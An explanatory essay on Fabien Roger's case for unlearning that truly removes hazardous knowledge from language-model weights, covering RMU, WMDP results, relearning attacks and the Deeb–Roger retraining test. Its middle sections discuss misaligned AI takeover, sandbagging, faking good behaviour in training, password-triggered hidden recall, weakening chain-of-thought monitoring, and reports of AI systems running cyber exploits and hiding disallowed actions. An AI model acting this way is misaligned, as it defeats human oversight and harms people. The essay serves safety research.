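# Fabien Roger's case for unlearning that removes knowledge from a language model's weights

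## What unlearning does, and how hiding knowledge differs from removing it

Machine unlearning techniques change a trained AI model so that it no longer shows some chosen piece of knowledge but keeps the rest of what it learned. Researchers first studied them to protect privacy. AI safety researchers later saw that they could also help prevent misuse, because a language model that has lost its knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous cannot pass that knowledge on. In October 2024, Fabien Roger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that safety requires a strict form of unlearning that removes the information from the model entirely. According to Roger, the methods of the time mostly left the information in place and made it harder to access.

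A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It acquires most of this knowledge during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict a huge body of text. No single weight corresponds to a single fact, so a developer cannot delete a fact the way one deletes a row from a database.

Developers have several reasons to want a deletion anyway, which Liu (2024) sorts into two groups in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*. In the first, a person or publisher wants to withdraw data under the European Union's "right to be forgotten" or copyright law. In the second, the developer wants to correct the model because something it learned is out of date, toxic or dangerous. Liu thinks corrections can be useful without any formal guarantee, since no law requires them. Roger's proposal doesn't fit neatly into either group,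 because its purpose is correction but its standard is closer to the strict one a data owner might demand.

The obvious remedy, removing the offending text from the training data and training again from scratch, is expensive, and the text is hard to find. Liu gives the example of locating every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read). A fact such as who holds the US presidency appears in news articles, books and casual messages, in many different wordings. Developers can separately leave dangerous material out of the next model's pretraining text, but this doesn't change a model that already exists.

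Training a model to refuse dangerous questions costs far less. But refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, and users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed unlearning as the answer, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that is no longer in the model.

### Gradient difference and RMU

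Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. Each step nudges the weights in the direction that brings the loss down. The simplest way to unlearn is to run this backwards on the material the model should lose (the forget set) and nudge the weights so that the loss goes up. On its own this tends to wreck the model, so developers usually add ordinary training on material the model should keep (the retain set). The combination is gradient difference, which Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write as

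$$\text{Loss} = -\text{Loss}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \text{Loss}_{\text{retain}}$$

Training lowers this total partly by raising the loss on the forget set, which has a minus sign in front of it. The retain coefficient α sets how much the retain set counts. A large α protects the model's other abilities but weakens the forgetting. At α = 0, nothing protects those abilities, and the method becomes plain gradient ascent. The forget loss also has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it indefinitely. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which plain ascent drove a model's perplexity, another measure of bad prediction, to the order of 10<sup>71</sup>.

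The formula covers only how likely the model is to produce certain words, not where the weights hold a fact. Training might make those words unlikely by scrambling the fact, or by leaving the fact alone and disrupting the route from it to the output. Shankar and colleagues think training mostly does the second. They argue that gradient ascent starts a new path from wherever the original training ended, rather than retracing the path that training took. They cite a mathematical result that, in networks with more weights than they need, ascent can raise the loss while leaving the internal representations largely intact.

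Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, is the method that Li and colleagues introduced, and it works on the inside of the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU picks one fairly early layer and trains the model on two goals at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h(t) - h_0(t)\|^2$$

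Here *h*(*t*) stands for the activations at the chosen layer on a token *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) for those of the frozen original model. The vector **u** has a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and *c* makes it large. The first term pulls the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless signal that the later layers cannot process. The second term keeps the activations on other text close to what they were, and α again sets the balance between the two. Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three layers. They used Wikipedia articles for the retain set because they had found that text too close to the hazardous material taught the model some of it again. The finished model produces gibberish when asked about a hazardous topic.

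### How researchers judged success in 2024

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing questions about actual weapons would be dangerous, so the questions cover related and preparatory knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

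RMU brought the scores close to that floor. The biology accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its cybersecurity accuracy fell from 44.0% to 28.2%. Its score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Accuracy fell similarly on 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had withheld as too sensitive to publish. RMU also lowered accuracy on harmless questions in related subjects. On MMLU's virology questions, Zephyr dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, no better than guessing.

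A low score shows only that the model does not pick the right letter, so they ran two further checks. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated jailbreak against a larger model, Yi-34B. The attack succeeded in under 50 steps before unlearning, but produced only gibberish in 2,500 steps afterwards. The jailbreak check used only two questions, so it is weak evidence of robustness.

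Li and colleagues took the failed probes as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. Elsewhere in the paper they are less confident, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, performance came back. They set this result aside because they had in mind companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning as the last step before release. The result was also ambiguous because the forget set contains the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, so fine-tuning may have uncovered knowledge still in the model or taught it again.

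### The 2024 evidence of hiding

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, got rid of much of that ambiguity by fine-tuning on text with next to nothing to teach about the hazardous topics. They worked with the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B. For comparison they trained two more versions themselves, one with negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent, and one with ordinary refusal training. These are the accuracies on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%:

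| Method | After unlearning or refusal training | After fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Training on ten unrelated examples undid about nine-tenths of RMU's effect. Those examples cannot have taught the model virology, so the virology must still have been in the weights. The knowledge also came back more fully after RMU than after plain refusal training, which RMU was meant to improve on. Łucki and colleagues concluded that these unlearning methods mainly obscure knowledge. They also confirmed that probes can read very little from the activations after RMU, which shows that a probe can fail to find knowledge the model still has.

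*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note by Arditi and Chughtai (2024), explains part of the mechanism. They compared Zephyr's activations before and after RMU and found that on hazardous prompts, the unlearned model's activations are flooded with "junk", their term for the large random signal in the training formula. When they removed the junk, the model wrote coherent sentences again and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. They attributed the remaining loss to something deeper than this shallow effect. They guessed that RMU had diverted neurons that used to serve the hazardous topics, but their preliminary checks were inconclusive.

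The biology knowledge that the first analysis could not recover was evidently still in the model, and it may not have been hidden very deeply. Łucki and colleagues tried a finer-grained intervention of the same kind, without changing any weights, and accuracy reached 64.7%, level with the original model. The remaining cybersecurity knowledge is harder to judge, because the original model was not far above chance on those questions.

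Two years later, a survey by Shankar and colleagues, which covers work up to mid-2026, reaches the same verdict. It grades methods on three levels: suppressing behaviour, weakening the internal representations, and true forgetting, defined as equivalence to a model trained without the forget set. Shankar and colleagues place gradient difference on the lowest level and find no method that reliably reaches the highest. They also hold that benchmarks such as WMDP cannot show that knowledge is gone. Their case against RMU rests largely on work by Łucki and colleagues, so it is not a second, independent finding.

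Newer experiments test whether unlearned knowledge returns after further training. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five unlearning methods, including gradient difference and RMU, to Llama 3.2 and then trained the resulting models further. Most of them regained the target knowledge, even when the new training material was benign. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), RMU versions of Llama 3.1 regained about 27 percentage points on the WMDP benchmark after a modest amount of relearning. Low benchmark scores are still treated as a sign of success, however. *RA²* (2026), which presents a newer method, reports 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions as a good result, though it describes the effect as "suppression".

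### Suppression, removal and resistance to relearning

Deeb and Roger illustrate removal with a harmless fact, that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn this, and the model then does no better than chance at choosing between 1948 and 1949. If the weights still contain the year and the training has only blocked its use, the developer has only suppressed the fact. The right intervention may recover the year, as it did with Zephyr's knowledge of virology.

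Removal means that the weights no longer carry the year at all. Deeb and Roger make this exact with a thought experiment. Imagine a world in which the founding year was 1949, and in which a developer trained the same model and put it through the same unlearning. If the year is truly gone, the finished weights in that world should not differ in any predictable way from the finished weights in ours. In symbols,

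$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where *Y* is the correct answer, θ the weights after training and *U* the unlearning process. The quantity *I*, mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here it is zero: someone who studied the unlearned weights with unlimited skill would learn nothing about whether the answer is 1948 or 1949. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. No unlearning of dates is needed to rule out a World Health Organization a million years old. The definition also demands less than true forgetting in the sense of Shankar and colleagues. A model with its weights replaced by random numbers would satisfy it, which is why the retain set matters.

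Resistance to relearning is how much data and computing it takes to teach the model 1948 again. Removal does not make this amount large, because a model that has lost the year can still read English and still has the concepts of an organization and a founding date. One sentence in the prompt supplies the answer, and a short round of fine-tuning would put it back into the weights. Roger grants that removal cannot stop a model from relearning what someone provides in context, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) raises the same limit for models that learn well from their prompts.

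Experiments also show that absence of knowledge and resistance to relearning do not always go together. A model retrained from scratch without the forget set is the clearest case of absence, since it never had the knowledge. *UNO* (2025) compared such image generators with unlearned ones. The retrained model learned the missing material more readily than any of the unlearned models on handwritten digits, but less readily on celebrity faces. The retrained model also took longest to learn the missing material in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), which used a language model and facts about invented authors. A model can also look resistant because it is broken. In the TRIAGE experiments, some models regained little knowledge only because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

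Relearning speed is therefore a poor measure of whether knowledge was removed. If a model answers "1948" after fifty steps of training on that fact, we can't tell from the step count whether the year had been hidden or removed, and Deeb and Roger point out that there is no reliable baseline to compare it with. Their retraining test avoids this problem by training the model on other unlearned facts, but not on the one being tested.

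## Roger's argument for removal, and the case for weaker protection

Roger published his post on 14 October 2024, just after the paper in which he and Aghyad Deeb introduced the retraining test. He had joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in early 2023, and he did the work for the paper there before moving to Anthropic. The post is short, and some of it is openly a list of hopes. With a few details from the paper filled in, its argument for removal goes like this:

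1. A language model memorizes dangerous facts during pretraining, and people who want to do harm could get those facts from it.
2. Suppression leaves those facts open to the next jailbreak that someone discovers.
3. Nobody can try every jailbreak, so developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists them. RMU held up against many automated attacks, but people broke it with prompts they had written by hand.
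4. Removal protects even against jailbreaks that nobody has thought of yet.
5. Developers can check for removal by fine-tuning, as in the retraining test, which is easier than checking for jailbreak resistance.
6. Unlearning research should therefore aim for removal.

Step 5 is the least obvious. In the comments on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger explained why he thinks a failed fine-tuning attack proves more than a failed jailbreak. Finding a jailbreak takes ingenuity and patience, whereas fine-tuning favours the attacker so heavily that even modest effort achieves a lot. He considers it hopeless to defend a model against someone who has its weights and decent resources. That is a problem for anyone who wants to publish a tamper-proof model, but it makes the test informative, because fine-tuning will probably recover any knowledge still in the weights.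 Roger also expects the test to work fairly well on a model that is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), because the fine-tuning rewards correct answers to questions like those in the test, which should push the model to try.

He also said the test would become unreliable if someone learned to make models that really do resist fine-tuning. A developer could then build a model that seems to have forgotten the hazardous facts but recalls them whenever the prompt contains a password. The test would miss these facts even though they were still in the weights. Step 5 therefore holds only as long as fine-tuning attacks keep succeeding.

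### Misuse and misaligned AI

The steps above deal with misuse, where removal also means the developer doesn't have to guess what a user intends. Most of Roger's proposals concern a different danger, a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) that tries to take power from humans. No outsider has to jailbreak such a model, because the model itself is trying to use what it knows. Roger was thinking of early transformative AIs, which are powerful enough to change the world drastically but not yet far beyond human intelligence. He asks which knowledge such an AI could work out again after losing it.

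Some removed knowledge would be very hard for a model to rediscover. Roger's examples are biology, especially virology, and facts about the AI's own situation, such as who runs the lab that built it and where that lab stands in world politics. A model can't work out the name of a chief executive just by thinking harder. Roger therefore expects removing such facts to reduce the risk of a takeover even if the AI is very good at reasoning that humans cannot read.

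An AI could probably reconstruct other knowledge if it had enough time to think. Roger includes in this category everything about how a misaligned AI could gain power, such as the idea that it might behave well during training to protect its real goals. He also includes the known classes of software vulnerability, persuasion strategies and jailbreaks. Removing this knowledge helps only if the AI has to rediscover it where others can see. The kind of model Roger had in mind writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A person or another model can read this reasoning and might notice an AI rediscovering how to break into servers.

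Roger argues that unlearning would hamper a takeover. An AI that knows no biology would struggle to threaten anyone with a bioweapon. If 90% of the software flaws an AI "knows" are fake, an attempt to hack its way out of a data centre would probably expose it. An AI that has never read about takeovers would have to plan one without knowing what countermeasures people have prepared, or even which of its thoughts they can read. Roger prefers unlearning to coup probes, which are classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of takeover planning, because he thinks developers can more easily test whether unlearning has worked.

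Roger doesn't want every AI to lose all of this knowledge. An AI that does conceptual alignment research needs knowledge of how a misaligned AI might deceive people. One that works on cybersecurity, defences against persuasion or making monitors harder to jailbreak needs knowledge of the relevant attack techniques. He therefore suggests that developers make variants of a model with different knowledge. If they filter the pretraining data instead of using unlearning, they could train a minimal base model without the specialized knowledge and then build up its abilities in particular fields.

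Under these exceptions, an AI that studies how to catch misaligned AIs keeps the knowledge that would be most useful to a misaligned one, so developers would need another safeguard for it. Facts about the AI's situation are also harder to keep from a model than Roger suggests. An AI that searches the web or reads its company's email will soon relearn the name of the person in charge, even after unlearning has removed it. This is less of a problem for virology, at least when the developer controls what the model can look up.

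### Whether monitors can still read the reasoning

Roger's hopes for dealing with knowledge that an AI could reconstruct depend on the AI reasoning in writing, and that premise has weakened since 2024. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in this kind of monitoring, but they warned that it might be fragile and that decisions during a model's development could destroy it.

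By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had seen signs that their models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

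In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for the causes. They found that base models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, as do models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, can make it better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. They call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but still conclude that as models grow more intelligent, their written reasoning will become harder to monitor.

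None of this directly tests the case Roger described, in which a model has lost its knowledge of a class of software flaw and has to rediscover it. That might take much longer reasoning than the problems a model can solve silently, and the model might still need to write that reasoning down. But the trend weakens his argument, and the danger is no longer hypothetical. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

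The trend doesn't weaken Roger's case for removing virology knowledge, because he never assumed that anyone could read the AI's reasoning about it. Removing knowledge of routes to power and known software flaws may now only slow an AI down, without giving a monitor much chance to catch it rediscovering that knowledge. Lindsey's team is working on tools that inspect a model's internal activations. If these tools can detect an AI rediscovering removed knowledge, they could replace the written reasoning that Roger relied on.

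Roger also expects removal to become less effective as AIs become more powerful, because they will be able to rediscover more of what developers removed, with less help from their prompts. He thinks removal could help during the critical period when AIs first become both very dangerous and very useful, especially if they get there without a radical change in how developers build them. He doesn't expect it to reduce the risk from radically superintelligent AI.

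### The case for making knowledge hard to reach

Removal also doesn't stop people from misusing allowed knowledge. Roger's example is a developer who wants an AI to help students with capture-the-flag contests, in which they practise breaking into computer systems. The developer has to leave the hacking knowledge in, and criminals can then use it too. Roger thinks probably nothing can help in this case, because it is so hard to know whether a user's intentions are legitimate.

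Dearnaley, a commenter on the post, replied that this sounded more like a security and authentication problem than an AI problem. On this view, a company should find out who its users are and decide what to give them. Roger answered that he would be glad if security could solve the problem, but that for most uses it can't. A company can almost never tell whether a Google account belongs to a student or a professional hacker, and inside a company the person misusing the model may be an employee who is authorized to log in. This is why AI companies are tempted to rely on monitoring and refusals, which Roger agreed are far from perfect protection.

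Dearnaley's point is stronger than Roger's reply allows, because Roger's own plan for model variants depends on authentication. If one variant knows about software flaws and another doesn't, somebody has to decide who gets which. Authentication can be useful for this even if it doesn't work for everyone, since a company could give the more knowledgeable variant only to the few customers it has checked carefully and give the general public the other. Removal would then protect against the large majority of users, whom the company can't identify.

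A broader objection, which Deeb and Roger concede in their paper, is that removal may be more than safety requires. They write that it might be enough to make information sufficiently hard to access, and that a model could in principle resist jailbreaks without losing the information. The protection needed depends on who the developer is worried about, and the paper distinguishes several cases. Suppression is enough for users who might come across something dangerous by accident. If an attacker wants to retrain the model cheaply, the developer needs resistance to relearning as well as removal. Removal is best suited to attackers who lack the dangerous knowledge and try to extract it with a jailbreak or some other trick.

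Even against those attackers, a company that keeps its weights private has a good case for suppressing knowledge instead of removing it. The ten-example fine-tuning that undid RMU requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Without either, an attacker can only send prompts, and the company can watch for suspicious ones and close the account. Suppression then only has to make an attack slow or conspicuous enough that the company notices before the attacker has learned much.

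Deeb and Roger respond mainly that developers have no reliable way to tell when suppression is good enough, and that past estimates were too optimistic. They don't deny that it could be good enough, and they leave open that someone may find a less demanding target that still gives strong guarantees. If researchers learned to measure jailbreak resistance well, step 3 of the argument would be much weaker, and companies that keep their weights private could reasonably choose suppression. Better measurement would matter less for published weights, because anyone can fine-tune them.

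Another exchange under the post helps explain why suppression looks worse as a defence against a misaligned AI. A commenter wondered whether the retraining test is too strict. If a magic scalpel cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model and left a hole of exactly that shape, a little fine-tuning on Harry Potter might restore all of it, and the test would wrongly suggest that the knowledge had been there all along. The commenter thought developers might have to fill such holes with synthetic data.

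Roger doubted that the test would be wrong. If fine-tuning can recover the knowledge from the hole, he asked, why be confident that a person misusing the model couldn't do the same, or that a misaligned model wouldn't detect the hole and use it to work out the answer when it had a strong reason to? He gave the example of a tool that replaces every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite. Anyone who spotted the pattern could recover the truth by reversing the answers. Roger's argument is the stronger one. A hole that reveals what used to fill it still carries information about the right answers, so it fails the paper's definition of removal as well as its test.

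### Skills and tendencies

Roger built his argument around facts because they are the easiest to test, but he thinks it extends to most skills. Writing Python requires knowledge of Python's syntax, and writing recursive functions (functions that call themselves) requires knowledge of certain patterns. Models from 2024 could not have worked out these patterns from scratch, so a developer could in principle remove them like any other information.

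Dearnaley was less sure that facts and skills would behave alike. Research on the inner workings of models suggests that they store unrelated facts and skills in different kinds of circuits. In a few cases researchers had found the circuit behind a skill and edited it directly, but they had not managed this with large collections of essentially random facts. If that is right, skills might be easier to remove than facts, but their removal would be harder to check. The retraining test needs pieces of knowledge that don't help a model guess one another, and Deeb and Roger admit that an ability like coding doesn't divide up that way.

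Tendencies, such as a habit of making threats, fit the idea of removal even less well. Deeb and Roger define removal by whether the weights reveal the answer to a question, and a tendency isn't an answer. A model can know what a threat is without ever making one.

Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, nevertheless hoped to unlearn unwanted tendencies before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does now and then, so a model that never attempts a hack will never be rewarded for one. The researchers had spent eight months on hundreds of small experiments, in which fine-tuning typically brought unlearned material back almost immediately. They also wanted to make unlearning more selective, so that it disrupts less of the rest of the model.

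Roger asked in the comments what unlearning would add. If the goal is a model that never tries anything bad, that goal concerns behaviour rather than information, and developers already have refusal training and similar methods for it. If the goal is a model that can't relearn bad behaviour, he asked what information unlearning would remove.

Sondej granted that suppressing the behaviour "would indeed be enough" if the suppression were robust. But later training tends to damage a model's refusal mechanism, so Sondej would feel safer with the bad behaviour gone from the weights, especially if removing it took little extra effort. Sondej asked only for a model that could withstand low-effort fine-tuning attacks.

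Roger replied that developers who can recognize bad behaviour during training can simply penalize it. If they can recognize it only in some situations, he would bet that the model learns to behave well in those and badly elsewhere, whether or not they call the training unlearning. He guessed that they would do better to look harder for bad behaviour and build training tasks where it is easy to see, though he said experiments could change his mind.

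Sondej agreed that the model would probably learn to behave well only where someone could check. Sondej added that simple unlearning is very close to penalizing a model in reinforcement learning, and that plain gradient ascent is equivalent to it. Roger accepted the comparison but thought it showed that "unlearning" is a misleading name for training a model to do less of something. Sondej conceded that the name might mislead and restated the proposal as making both unlearning and negative rewards more selective.

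The main question left between Roger and Sondej was whether greater selectivity is worth the effort. Sondej had just tried a more selective technique on a model's tendency to make threats, and it damaged the model's general ability to predict text less than the baseline method did. Fine-tuning designed to bring the threats back still succeeded, though apparently a little more slowly. This was an early trial, but it supports Roger's view that unlearning a tendency is so far a more careful kind of behavioural training, without the guarantee that removal would give for facts.

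## Do present methods remove knowledge? The retraining test and its results

Roger's argument depends on developers being able to check whether knowledge has left the weights. The formal definition, $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$, requires the unlearned weights to reveal nothing about the right answer, but nobody can test this directly. To test it for the founding year of the World Health Organization, someone would have to train many models in worlds where the year was 1948 and many in worlds where it was 1949, then compare their weights after unlearning. In practice, an investigator can only attack the one model that exists and count how many questions it answers correctly.

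A successful attack proves a lot. Suppose an attacker uses the weights to answer questions such as "1948 or 1949?" and has no other way to find the answers. If 90% of the answers are right, a standard result in information theory (Fano's inequality) implies that the weights carry at least 0.53 bits about each answer on average, out of a possible one bit. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might have worked. Deeb and Roger therefore describe the problem as a contest between a developer and an attacker:

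$$U^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{U}\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\right]$$

The developer applies the unlearning method *U* to two groups of facts, T and V. The attacker receives the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and looks for the attack that recovers the most facts in V. The best method, *U*\*, minimizes the number of facts in V that the strongest attack recovers. Deeb and Roger study one attack, retraining on T.

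### How the test works

1. The developer collects facts that the model knows and should lose. They must be independent, so that someone who had all but one of them, along with the rest of the training data, could not realistically guess the last one.
2. The tester splits the facts at random into T and V.
3. The developer makes the model unlearn both groups.
4. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, with the right answers.
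5. The tester scores the model on V and compares the result with that of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

For example, a tester might retrain the model on the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980, then ask when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. The first date doesn't help anyone work out the second, 1975. If the model can again answer such questions reliably, the dates must have stayed in its weights, and the retraining undid whatever stopped the model from using them.

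This inference requires the facts in T and V to be independent. The original WMDP benchmark contains two almost identical questions about the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in T and the other in V, retraining on the first would teach the model the answer to the second. Independence also allows much more retraining. Other relearning tests often train on facts related to the ones they measure, so they have to stop after a few examples or risk teaching the model the answers.

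The random split supports Roger's expectation that the test would work on a sandbagging model. The questions in V differ from those in T only by chance, so to keep failing on V, the model would have to remember which questions the retraining had covered. Deeb and Roger did not try the test on such a model.

### The 2024 experiment

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with four datasets:

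| Dataset | Example of a fact | Where the model learned it | What keeps the facts independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Pretraining | The questions ask for the exact years of separate 20th-century events |
| MMLU | The moving-coil circuit of a dynamometer wattmeter should have high resistance | Pretraining | T and V never share a subject category |
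| WMDP-Deduped | Linux's seccomp mode restricts the system calls a process can make | Pretraining | A filter takes out skill questions and near-duplicates |
| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Fine-tuning before the experiment | A program generates the names and years at random |

The filter for WMDP-Deduped kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, and most of those it removed would have been safe to keep. In every dataset, Deeb and Roger used five parts of 157 questions each. Four parts made up T, with 628 questions, and the fifth was V.

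Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a simpler method that writes out every wrong option in a multiple-choice question as a plain statement, then trains the model on those statements in the ordinary way. All three methods used plain sentences, while the retraining and scoring used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by damaging the model's handling of one format. Deeb and Roger adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained tasks fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

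RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. Retraining then brought accuracy back close to its original level on all three datasets of pretraining knowledge. Deeb and Roger summarize the result with a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

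For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was above 88% for every method.

This measure makes recovery look somewhat larger than it is, because correct guesses count as recovery. In an invented example, the original model scores 60% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 54%, so the recovery rate is 54/60, or 90%. But a model that knows nothing and guesses among four options would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to correct for guessing gives (54 − 25)/(60 − 25), or 83%. If the original model again scored 60%, a reported rate of 88% would correspond to about 79% of its above-chance accuracy, which is still far from removal.

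The scores are also noisy, with an uncertainty that Deeb and Roger put at up to 5.5 percentage points. They tried six learning rates (the size of each training step) and reported the best result on V, which favours the attacker a little. But they also retrained the original model, so some of this advantage should cancel out in the ratio.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they had to spare the model's other abilities. They increased the strength of RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retained tasks fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Retraining still recovered much of the model's accuracy on the forgotten years, so the unlearning had severely damaged the model without removing the dates. They also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published and recovered most of its lost accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on how Deeb and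 Roger applied RMU.

### The birthdays correction

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger reported that no method came close to halving accuracy after retraining on any of the four datasets. This was wrong for the birthdays. A reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some names in their data appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers fell below 35%.

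A recovery rate of 35% here means that almost none of the knowledge came back. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it scored as high as 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that score would equal a recovery rate only a little below 35%. On this dataset, two simple methods therefore seem to have removed almost all the knowledge.

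The results for the other three datasets did not change, so the main finding still holds. The correction matters more for the many experiments that teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove them. Researchers design tests this way to have full control over what the model knows. TOFU, a popular benchmark built on invented authors, is one example. Deeb and Roger now warn that such tests may make unlearning look better than it is, though they saw the effect on only one dataset.

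Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. A commenter on Roger's post suggested another explanation, that the model may memorize each random birthday in isolation because the birthdays are unrelated. That could make them easier to erase and could also stop retraining on some birthdays from bringing back the others. Roger found this plausible but doubted that it was the main cause. The exact year of a historical event is also a fairly isolated fact, so if this explanation were right, the Years dataset should have fallen somewhere between the birthdays and the other two datasets, but it behaved like the other two.

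In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues provide some support for the view that fine-tuning makes the difference. They built a benchmark of 28,600 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and found that models respond differently to unlearning depending on whether the knowledge came from pretraining or fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a model on the target facts before unlearning them, forgetting was smoother and retention was 10–50% higher. The facts are real, so the difference can't come from their being invented. But smoother forgetting doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. A more direct experiment would mix invented birthdays into the pretraining text and then try to unlearn them, but Roger pointed to earlier work that found it surprisingly hard to plant synthetic facts that way.

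Unlearning can also fail on facts that a model learned by fine-tuning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a study in which strategic prompts recovered information that appeared to be gone in standard tests. The study used TOFU, and according to 何 (2026), in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, the prompts succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts against four unlearning methods that change the weights, compared with 87.5% against a model with no unlearning.

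### Could the test be wrong?

The test could falsely detect knowledge that isn't there, which was the worry about the "Harry Potter-shaped hole" left by a perfect scalpel. Using independent facts addresses this worry in a different way from Roger's answer. Facts about Harry Potter belong to one story, so some of them help a model guess others, and a careful tester would not split them between T and V. When the facts are unrelated dates, retraining can recover the answers only from what remains in the weights.

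It is more likely that the test misses knowledge that is there. Retraining on T helps with V only if the same mechanism hides both. Deeb and Roger concede that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, the test would probably fail to recover V. They built a difficult case to see how far this worry goes:

- They taught a model random birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, until it answered 98% correctly.
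- They then froze that half and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. This could not erase the birthdays from the first half, so it could only hide them.
- They used other random birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to hide the dates person by person and couldn't simply stop answering questions about birthdays.

Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the retained ones was 82%. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%, without the many attempts it had taken to hide them.

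This result also helps with the puzzle of the corrected dataset. If retraining on some facts could not recover others because the facts were isolated, it should have failed here too, since these were also random birthdays. The low recovery in the main experiment is therefore more likely to reflect real removal. The stress test is still not the hardest case, because a single round of unlearning hid all the facts in the same half of the model. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result applies to knowledge that a model hides in a more natural way.

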